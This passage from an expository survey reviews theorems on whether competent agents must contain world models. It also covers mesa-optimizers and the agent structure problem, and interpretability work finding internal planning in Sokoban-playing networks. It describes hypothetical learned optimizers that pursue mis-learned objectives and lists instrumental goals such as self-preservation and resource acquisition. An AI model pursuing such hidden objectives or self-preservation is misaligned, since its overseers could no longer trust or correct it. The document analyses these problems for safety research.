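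*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) applies these ideas to detecting mesa-optimizers. It defines agency as a balance between curiosity, which drives an agent to improve its predictions, and *empowerment*, the largest mutual information the agent can create between its actions and its later state. A mouse that can reliably reach any of four places has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that cannot move has none. Kapelko proposes measuring a system's agency by comparing the reward that its behaviour maximizes with the reward of an ideal agent that balances curiosity and empowerment.

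Kapelko admits that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds", and the mathematics has serious gaps. Kapelko claims that the agency function is convex but argues only that it is smooth. As written, the formula also has the agent minimizing its empowerment, the opposite of what the text describes. The empirical support is a list of six goals useful to almost any agent, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Kapelko classifies as forms of curiosity or empowerment. Using the measure would require first working out what reward a system maximizes. The measure also could not show whether the system runs a search, because it compares rewards and not mechanisms.

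## Theorems that competent agents must model their world

Active inference assumes that an agent has a model of its world. A *selection theorem* proves that any system that performs well enough on some class of tasks must have a certain internal feature, so such a theorem could derive the model instead of assuming it. Wentworth introduced the term in 2021 with evolution, markets and the training of neural networks in mind, since all three keep what performs well and discard the rest. If every network that performs well has a feature, engineers can infer that their own network has it if it performs well, even if they cannot interpret its internals.

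The converse is easier to prove, because an agent with a perfect model and enough computing power can work out what each action leads to and pick the best one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that most classical results about control have this form. They show that an agent can act optimally by using beliefs about hidden states, but not that it has to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents do not need explicit models, because they can keep sensing the world and reacting to it.

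### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, the system is in a random state S, the regulator chooses a response R to it, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators minimize the entropy of Z.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose a regulator heats a room on some cold days but not on others, which produces two different temperatures. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so it is lowest when the regulator always chooses one of the two responses, and mixing them is worse. If both responses lead to the same temperature, mixing does no harm but is needlessly complicated.

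The "model" in the title is the function h, which is much less than the title suggests and can even be constant. If closing a window keeps the room at 20 °C in any weather, the best regulator always closes it, and its response carries no information about the weather. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem excludes good regulators that are needlessly complicated. The regulator also responds directly to the state of the system, so it has nothing to infer or predict.

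Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator sees only data related to the state, and must store information in memory before it learns which of several tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, its memory must preserve the whole probability distribution over states given the data.

For example, a mouse sniffs a box that may contain cheese worth 1, and only later sees a crumb that it could eat instead of opening the box. After one smell the chance of cheese is 0.4, and after another it is 0.6. If the crumb is worth 0.5, the mouse should eat it after the first smell and open the box after the second. A mouse that stored both smells as the same memory would choose wrongly after one of them. Since the crumb could have any value between 0 and 1, the memory has to distinguish every pair of different probabilities. If the crumb were always worth 0.5, the mouse would only need to remember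 whether the chance of cheese was above one half. The mouse therefore has to keep a model because its tasks vary, and later theorems depend on the same idea.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what it means to have one. Their definition, like Biehl and Virgo's earlier one, lets an observer assign beliefs to an agent's internal states, but each belief is a set of possible environment states instead of a probability distribution. An agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty set of pairs of agent and environment states that all satisfy the goal, and the whole system never leaves this set once in it. The observer reads each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set.

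For example, a thermostat might control a heater in a room where the temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The temperature rises by one degree each minute while the heater is on and falls by one while it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is below 20 °C and off otherwise. The goal is to keep the temperature from 18 to 22 °C. If the heater starts on at 18 or 19 °C, or off at 20, 21 or 22 °C, the system never leaves these five combinations of heater state and temperature. The observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that it is 18 or 19 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is 20, 21 or 22 °C.

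These beliefs also change consistently. If it is 18 or 19 °C and the heater is on, the next temperature will be 19 or 20 °C, and a reading below 20 leaves only 19. The thermostat stays on, so the observer again assigns it the belief "18 or 19 °C". This belief is less precise than it could be, but it still includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that change consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

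The theorem covers every good regulator because it requires so little. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief assigned to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues accept that its model is trivial. The observer can also choose which beliefs to assign. The thermostat never leaves the smaller set "on at 19 °C, off at 20 °C" either, so an observer who used that set would interpret it as always knowing the exact temperature. The beliefs restate the fact that the system regulates, so they are not further evidence about its internal workings. Distinguishing trivial models from nontrivial ones would require a measure of how much the beliefs depend on the agent's state and change with what it senses, which Virgo and colleagues leave for later work.

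Control theory has a stricter result, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that a linear controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a 50-hertz hum of unknown loudness must contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. The principle holds for linear systems under stated conditions and has no equally general version for nonlinear ones.

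Ruffini's own theorem replaces these conditions with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the regulator lowers the complexity of the world's output by Δ bits, and knowing the regulator's program saves M bits in describing the world's program. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, Ruffini shows that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). He infers that a regulator with a large Δ almost certainly shares nearly Δ bits with its world.

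This inference fails because the bound covers each pair separately and there can be exponentially many pairs. For example, a world might print a fixed random string of a million bits unless something presses a button, in which case it prints only zeros. A regulator that presses the button has a Δ of nearly a million but shares almost no information with the world. Each such world is extremely improbable, but there are about 2^1,000,000 of them, and their total probability does not shrink as the string gets longer.

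### Switch points

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They use causal influence diagrams to describe a setting in which an experimenter intervenes on the environment and the agent adapts its decision. Their proof works by finding the exact point at which the agent changes its decision.

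Suppose the agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only on patients with an infection and treatment B only on patients without one. The agent has learned that 70% of patients are infected, but the experimenter has not. The experimenter announces that a fraction q of patients, picked at random, will have any infection cleared beforehand. Treatment A then works on 0.7(1 − q) of the patients and B on the rest. An agent that always chooses the better treatment gives A until q passes 2/7, where each treatment works on half of the patients, and then switches to B. The experimenter sees the switch and solves p(1 − 2/7) = 1/2 for the infected fraction p, which gives p = 0.7.

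To learn about causes, the experimenter vaccinates everybody and repeats the test. If the agent now switches at q = 1/6, its choices imply an infection rate of 60% among vaccinated patients. The agent has therefore learned that vaccination affects infection, and by how much. If the agent's regret is low but not zero, it may switch slightly early or late, so the experimenter recovers the probabilities only approximately.

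### General agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent adapts one task to many environments. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, and the agent observes its state. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions.

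The simplest goals are to be in one of a given set of states, or take one of a given set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth n. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

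The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues do not assume that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They assume only that it is competent, meaning that for every goal ψ up to depth n,

P(success on ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest possible probability of success on ψ)

Here δ is the failure rate. A δ of 0.5 allows the agent to succeed half as often as the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean estimates of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

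The extraction method gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. In the mouse's four-cell corridor, now without the limit of two moves, a push to the right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.8, and the experimenter wants to find this probability. The experimenter picks a number k and gives the mouse a goal with two options. In the first, the mouse pushes right at once, and at most k of its next ten pushes to the right from cell 3 reach cell 4. In the second, it pushes left at once, and more than k of the ten reach cell 4. The mouse can always get back to cell 3, so it can complete the ten trials under either option. Its only real decision is which option to attempt, and its first push reveals that decision.

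| k | Chance that at most k reach cell 4 | Chance that more than k do | Better first push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Left |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Left |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Right |

The best possible mouse switches from left to right at k = 8, the median number of successes. Dividing 8 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.8. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.5 may still push left at k = 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, but it must push right at k = 9. The experimenter's estimate would then be 0.8 or 0.9. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole environment. The experimenter needs only the agent's first action in each case and never has to let it carry out the goal.

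Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so 50 trials make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Even an agent that achieves only half of what is possible on goals of this depth determines the probability to within 0.1. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the error. For any failure rate below 1, the error tends to zero as the goals get deeper.

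Rare events are an exception in practice. With P = 0.01 and the same depth and failure rate, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. This is a serious gap for safety, where rare events may matter most.

### The experiment and its limits

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. With the deepest goals they used, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant that the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them.

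The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover a model known to be there, not whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one. The most experienced agents had seen each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' imperfect knowledge rather than from the method.

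Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They mean that training a general agent always involves learning a model, whether or not anyone designs the agent to have one. This only partly supports Brooks's opponents, because engineers may still be right to leave explicit models out of their designs if training produces implicit ones.

The conclusion also depends on the agent being competent from its first move, because the either-or goals require it to commit before it can try anything. An agent that started out ignorant and experimented before choosing would fail these goals at first, although many people would call it general. After experimenting it might pass, and the theorem would then apply to what it had learned.

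Competence is also hard to check. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, so measuring it exactly requires the knowledge of the environment that the extraction was supposed to provide. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, asking the same questions recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Asking them of Levine's delivery drone would reveal the map that labels a highway as the delivery address. This variant may be more useful for safety, but it assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

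A separate theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals are all about the next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about each result. Its policy would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, because every policy is optimal there. The shared transition probabilities in that world could be anything, so no procedure can put limits on even one transition probability by examining the policy. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that myopic agents need no world model. A myopic agent's policy does still contain comparisons between actions. If an optimal mouse pushes right to be in cell 4 at the next step, pushing right must be at least as likely to get it there as pushing left.

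Pursuing new goals requires less knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose the state includes the air pressure and a barometer reading. An agent can learn to predict both from the previous state without knowing which depends on the other. But if someone jams the barometer, the agent needs to know that this won't change the pressure. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent must learn this causal direction to achieve low regret across interventions, but not to achieve low regret across goals.

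### Random choices, partial views and average performance

Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that answers every either-or question by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its answers reveal nothing. Below that limit the method still works, but the guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.5, 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error rises from about 0.08 to about 0.13.

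Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be much less general. It only needs to compare two simple sequences, such as r arrivals in a row and a single miss. The optimal mouse would rather try for seven arrivals in a row than for one miss, because 0.8⁷ is 0.21 and the chance of a miss is 0.2. It prefers the miss to eight arrivals in a row, because 0.8⁸ is 0.17. An experimenter who sees these two choices can conclude that p⁷ ≥ 1 − p and p⁸ ≤ 1 − p, so p is between 0.797 and 0.812. The number of such goals the proof needs grows only in proportion to their depth.

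The theorem holds even when the agent cannot see the state. If all states produce the same observation, the agent never finds out where it is, but Cifuentes explains that the either-or goals do not require it to. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required pushes from cell 3, although it won't notice when it does. It only has to know the probability when it chooses its first action. Moving at random works as well as walking straight to the cell because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. The result is correct, but it shows little about what an agent must learn from its own limited viewpoint.

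Nayebi deals with this problem by making the goals about future observations. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, and an agent picks the less likely side with probability w. Its success rate is 0.75 − 0.5w, which falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction 2w/3. If the shortfall is 10%, the agent picks the less likely side 15% of the time. Limiting regret therefore limits how often the agent picks the less likely side, and this limit is strictest when the two probabilities differ most.

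This lets Nayebi assume only that regret is low on average over the bets, so an agent may fail some of them completely, as the agents in the 2025 experiment did. Richens and colleagues' theorem needs a limit on regret for every goal, but its bound on error shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper, for any failure rate below 1. Nayebi's bound never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals, so with an average regret of 5% it can't rule out an average error of 0.05.

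The same reasoning shows that an agent needs memory. Suppose the mouse is in the dark and feels a wall. After one history it must be in cell 1, and after another it must be in cell 4. It has to bet on whether it will stop feeling a wall if it pushes right. The chance of this is 80% in cell 1 and zero in cell 4. If the mouse's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way both times. The best it can do is always bet "no", which wins every time in cell 4 but only 20% of the time in cell 1, where betting "yes" would win 80% of the time. Its shortfall is zero in cell 4 and 75% in cell 1, an average of 37.5%. A mouse with a lower average shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

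Nayebi proves precise versions of this for partially observable worlds. As in Wentworth's repair, an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes histories with different consequences, at least where the difference affects the bets. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things its tasks never test. He derives other features from further assumptions about the tasks. For example, tasks that divide into separate blocks favour a modular memory, and tasks that alternate between regimes favour a variable that tracks the current regime. He compares such variables to primitives of emotion, although he proves only that the memory must reflect the regime.

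The model that these methods recover gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes a given action, but Nayebi proves that in general it does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the mouse pushes right from cell 2 and slips. A push to the left would also have failed if one patch of ice stops pushes in both directions, but it would probably have worked if each direction has its own independent chance of slipping. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities, so an agent could be optimal on every bet without knowing which world it was in.

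### The information in a single optimal policy

These theorems need an agent that accepts many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for only one. They consider an environment with n states and m actions in which the agent sees the state. The goal is to maximize a reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it just assigns an action to each state. Before seeing the policy, an observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the environment and the optimal policy is exactly

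I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits

With 3 states and 2 actions, this is 3 bits. The answer does not depend on the reward or on whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximizes the long-run average.

The proof uses a symmetry. With 3 states and 2 actions there are 2³ = 8 policies. If "left, left, left" is the best policy in some environment, exchanging the effects of left and right in the third state creates a new environment. There, "left, left, right" moves the agent exactly as "left, left, left" did before, so it is now the best policy. The exchange pairs each environment where the first policy is best with one where the second is best, and it preserves volume in the space of possible environments, so the two policies are best in equal shares of that space. A similar exchange connects any other two policies, so each of the eight is best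 in one eighth of the space. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits of information.

The argument would fail if ties were common, because an environment could then belong to several shares at once. Harwood and colleagues rule this out by showing that the difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They then construct an environment where the two policies differ in value, so the set of environments where they tie has no volume.

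A choice among eight policies can carry at most 3 bits of information, so the optimal policy carries as much information about the environment as it could. This holds whenever the observer's starting beliefs treat the actions as interchangeable. But if the observer already knows that pushing right always brings the mouse closer to the cheese, learning that the best policy is to push right tells the observer nothing new.

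Three bits are also far too few for a model that could predict anything. The environment has 12 independent transition probabilities, and the policy shows only which of two actions is better in each state. The formula applies even to an agent that collects its reward after a single step, provided it might start in any state. This fits with Richens and colleagues' theorem about myopic agents. Such an agent's policy contains n log₂ m bits of comparisons between actions, but these comparisons do not limit any individual transition probability. The remaining assumptions are restrictive too. Few real agents are exactly optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave for future work policies that are good but not optimal, random, or equipped with memory.

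Like Harwood and colleagues' result, Touchette and Lloyd's bound connects performance with information, but the information is about a system's current state rather than the laws by which the environment changes.

### Recoverable or represented?

The recovery theorems all show that someone who has the policy can work out facts about the environment. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, none of the theorems shows that the agent stores these facts in a usable form or consults them when it acts.

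A lookup table shows the difference. Suppose engineers who know the corridor's transition probabilities calculate the best first push for each of the either-or goals, along with the moves needed to complete it, and store the results in a device. The device passes every test, and the extraction method correctly returns 0.8 for a push to the right from cell 3. But the engineers did all the predicting when they calculated the table, and nothing inside the device represents 0.8 or predicts where a push will lead. The device has a world model only in the weak sense that the effects of actions can be worked out from its contents.

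One reply is that no table could be large enough. Cifuentes estimates that the number of goals grows as 2^(2^(n·s·a)) for depth n, s states and a actions. For the corridor, with 4 cells and 2 actions, even a depth of 3 gives a number with more than five million digits. An agent that could handle every goal would have to compute its answers from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to represent its model, but it assumes limited storage, which none of the theorems assume. The proofs use only a small selection of goals, and a table could hold the answers to those.

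The distinction matters for safety because a represented model can support behaviour that nobody has tested. The lookup device has no answer for a goal that its builders did not anticipate, but an agent that plans with the transition probabilities can find one, even for goals that its designers would never have given it. Richens and colleagues suggest that implicit world models could explain why AI systems acquire unexpected abilities. But their theorem only guarantees that the agent's policy contains enough information for some planner to solve new problems, and the agent may not have such a planner.

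Telling the two cases apart requires access to the mechanism. If an agent plans with a stored value of 0.8, changing it to 0.3 should coherently change all the agent's answers that depend on that push, whereas changing an entry in the table changes only one answer. Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this general kind when they edited a language model's activations and saw no change in its behaviour.

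Inspecting an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that its behavior doesn't show. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its failure rate would then be too high for the theorems to apply, and querying its choices might recover nothing, even though its activations encode the model.

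## Search inside trained networks: mesa-optimizers and the agent structure problem

One of the best-known arguments about danger from trained networks concerns whether they plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what it achieves, so the searching chess player is an optimizer and the lookup table isn't, even when they make the same moves. A bottle cap isn't one either, although its designer acted as one while looking for a way to keep water in a bottle.

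Training is also a search. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on a *base objective* that programmers chose. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below"), and the objective of that search is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever worked in training, and nobody writes it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A mesa-optimizer that looks for routes to red things would earn the full reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would plan an efficient route to the furniture.

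Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an observer would infer from complete knowledge of a system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, although a bottle cap's is only the trivial goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness and Kosoy's agency measure are both ways of looking for something like a behavioural objective, whereas finding a mesa-objective requires looking inside the system.

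### Why training might produce a search

Some tasks don't require search. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training on that game doesn't select for anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as situations become more varied, and illustrate this with a small model.

Suppose an environment has N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits of optimization in total. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own whenever it runs uses up f(x) of those bits. Training spends the rest on tuning the network's responses, and must divide this tuning among the N situations. The network's own search, by contrast, works at full strength in every situation. The optimization available in each situation is then

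(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 20 situations, the best x is 1, and the network's search supplies 1 bit out of 500.5. With 400 situations, the best x is 20, and the search supplies 20 bits out of 35. Without a search, each of the 400 situations would get only 25 bits.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that tuning for one situation never helps in another. Real situations overlap, so good general-purpose rules could perform as well as search for much longer than the formula suggests.

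They also argue that compression may favour search. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search can be a short description of a complicated policy. Writing out the route through a maze with 10,000 two-way forks takes up to 10,000 bits. A general maze-solving program may be shorter, and it would solve other mazes too. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a maze solver even if it used only one maze.

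Other pressures work against search. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out during training. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one performs no better than none. But memory makes search easier, because a network that can store intermediate results can compute for more steps. Training on human behaviour might also encourage search, since a network that can predict how people pursue goals may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own search.

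### Goals without search

Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that consistently push towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search makes this likely, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Searching a space using a represented objective clearly isn't sufficient to make a program a dangerous agent. A program that looks through a dictionary for the longest word does this, and it is harmless. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) mention a less obvious case from von Oswald and colleagues (2023), who argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, can fit a linear equation to examples in their input by minimizing an error. That would make transformers mesa-optimizers, but fitting an equation is not the behaviour of an agent.

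Search isn't necessary either, at least for behaviour that others would describe as pursuing a goal. AlphaGo's network plays well without looking ahead. If a company copied all of a dangerous planner's answers into a table, the table would be just as dangerous in the situations it covered. A network that doesn't search therefore isn't necessarily safe.

The definition also leaves "search" and "explicitly represented" undefined. The 2019 paper says that without a general and precise definition of an optimizer, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

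### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Engineers wouldn't need to recognise a search inside a network if good performance guaranteed one. *Agent structure problem*, a page on agent foundations, describes the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. It calls the conjecture "pre-formal" because the conjecture's terms still lack exact definitions. The selection theorems for world models concern only one part of an agent-like structure.

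Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might be one that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He mostly doubted that any definitions would make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original question at once. The claim would be true but empty, for example, if "agent-like behaviour" meant behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

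A giant lookup table looks like a counterexample. Garrabrant answers that producing such a table may require an agent-like architecture to find its entries, as the searching player did for the chess table. A short program that prints every possible table doesn't refute him, because picking out the good one would still require an agent-like process. He therefore proposed a longer conjecture, that if a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

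A reader asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Evolution arguably did the searching for the wasp. Garrabrant wanted his concept to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution could not get far beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing a mesa-optimizer.

The longer conjecture is plausible, but it wouldn't help engineers work out what is inside a network. If evolution counts as an agent-like architecture, gradient descent presumably does too, and gradient descent is in the causal history of nearly every modern network. The conjecture would then hold for all of these networks, whatever they contained.

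Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) took up the question for systems that steer far-away parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress. Alex Flint responded with the case of an agent whose world modelling and planning are both forms of gradient descent. This case is difficult because a single process could adjust the model and the plan together, so an inspector who expected a finished model and a separate planner might find neither.

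### Filtering policies by performance and length

In 2024, Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to state the problem mathematically. In their setting, an environment and a policy with a memory take turns exchanging observations and actions, each of which is 0 or 1.

The next step is to run every policy in every environment of some class and give it an overall score, perf(π, t), for what it has achieved by time t. The class must be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, a policy could succeed in all of them by following the left wall. Keeping only the policies that score at least r gives the set

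POL(t, r) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}

This set still contains lookup tables that copy the successful policies. To remove them, Altair adds a limit n on the length of a policy's description:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and length(π) ≤ n}

The limit has to leave room for at least one genuine agent, since otherwise no policy might pass.

Now suppose that struct(π) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how agent-like the policy's structure is. The team's working idea of an agent has a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. Let δ be the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal. The hoped-for theorem would say that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

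struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where ε tends to zero as the policy runs for longer and its performance approaches the ideal. From a network's size, running time and performance, an engineer could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must contain.

Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair said that the statement was not yet a conjecture, because struct, perf and the two classes had no definitions. He would be just as interested in a proof that policies can perform robustly without any agent structure.

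The limit on length matters because tables grow so quickly. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations that the policy might have received. With one bit per observation, there are 2 sequences of length one, 4 of length two, and so on. If each row stores a one-bit action, a table for t steps needs 2^(t+1) − 2 bits:

| Steps covered | Bits in the full table |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 22 | 8.4 million |
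| 42 | 8.8 trillion |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Suppose a planning program takes a million bits, however long it runs. A limit of 10 million bits then allows the planner but rules out a full table for more than 22 steps. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could hold a full table for at most 42 steps. Language is even harder to store in a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, and this network couldn't store even one bit for each.

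Here "length" must mean the length of the policy as written, not its Kolmogorov complexity, which is small even for the chess table. The short program that generates that table contains the search. Altair hopes that compressing a table will reveal the structure that produced it, as it does in this case.

These figures exclude only complete tables. Most sequences of tokens never occur in real text, so a large collection of rules for common situations might be short enough and good enough to pass. Altair also considers testing policies in a larger class of environments. A table would fail there because it would lack the right rows, but even slightly general rules might still work. The theorem would therefore have to exclude collections of rules as well as tables.

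### A network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have also looked for search directly. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a network that plays chess. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this work did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Look-ahead alone doesn't meet the 2019 definition, because a network can represent one likely continuation without comparing it with others.

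Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

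The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read those 32 numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from where. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra passes, the routes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately.

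To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random vectors in brackets:

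| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker because it is mostly selected examples. Bush and colleagues did not locate an objective in the network, so their results support the "search" part of the 2019 definition but do not establish the rest.

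Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They identified 59 of these as *path channels*. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The plan takes shape in several steps:

- The network marks a few squares next to each box, target and the agent, which starts short pieces of path.
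- Learned weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They continue in a straight line more readily than they turn.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension.
- The same weights carry negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
- Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

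When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. By editing the box-movement channels, they could make the agent take a different action of their choice in 86.3% of 10,000 cases. They also tested a prediction based on the mechanism by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10. The researchers found the main components in four other networks they trained separately. In the first network, 21 channels remain unexplained.

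Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The evidence for search is convincing, because competing paths exist side by side and the network discards those that fail. The objective is more debatable. They compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. But the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, and the activations don't encode a path's length. The network usually picks short paths only because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

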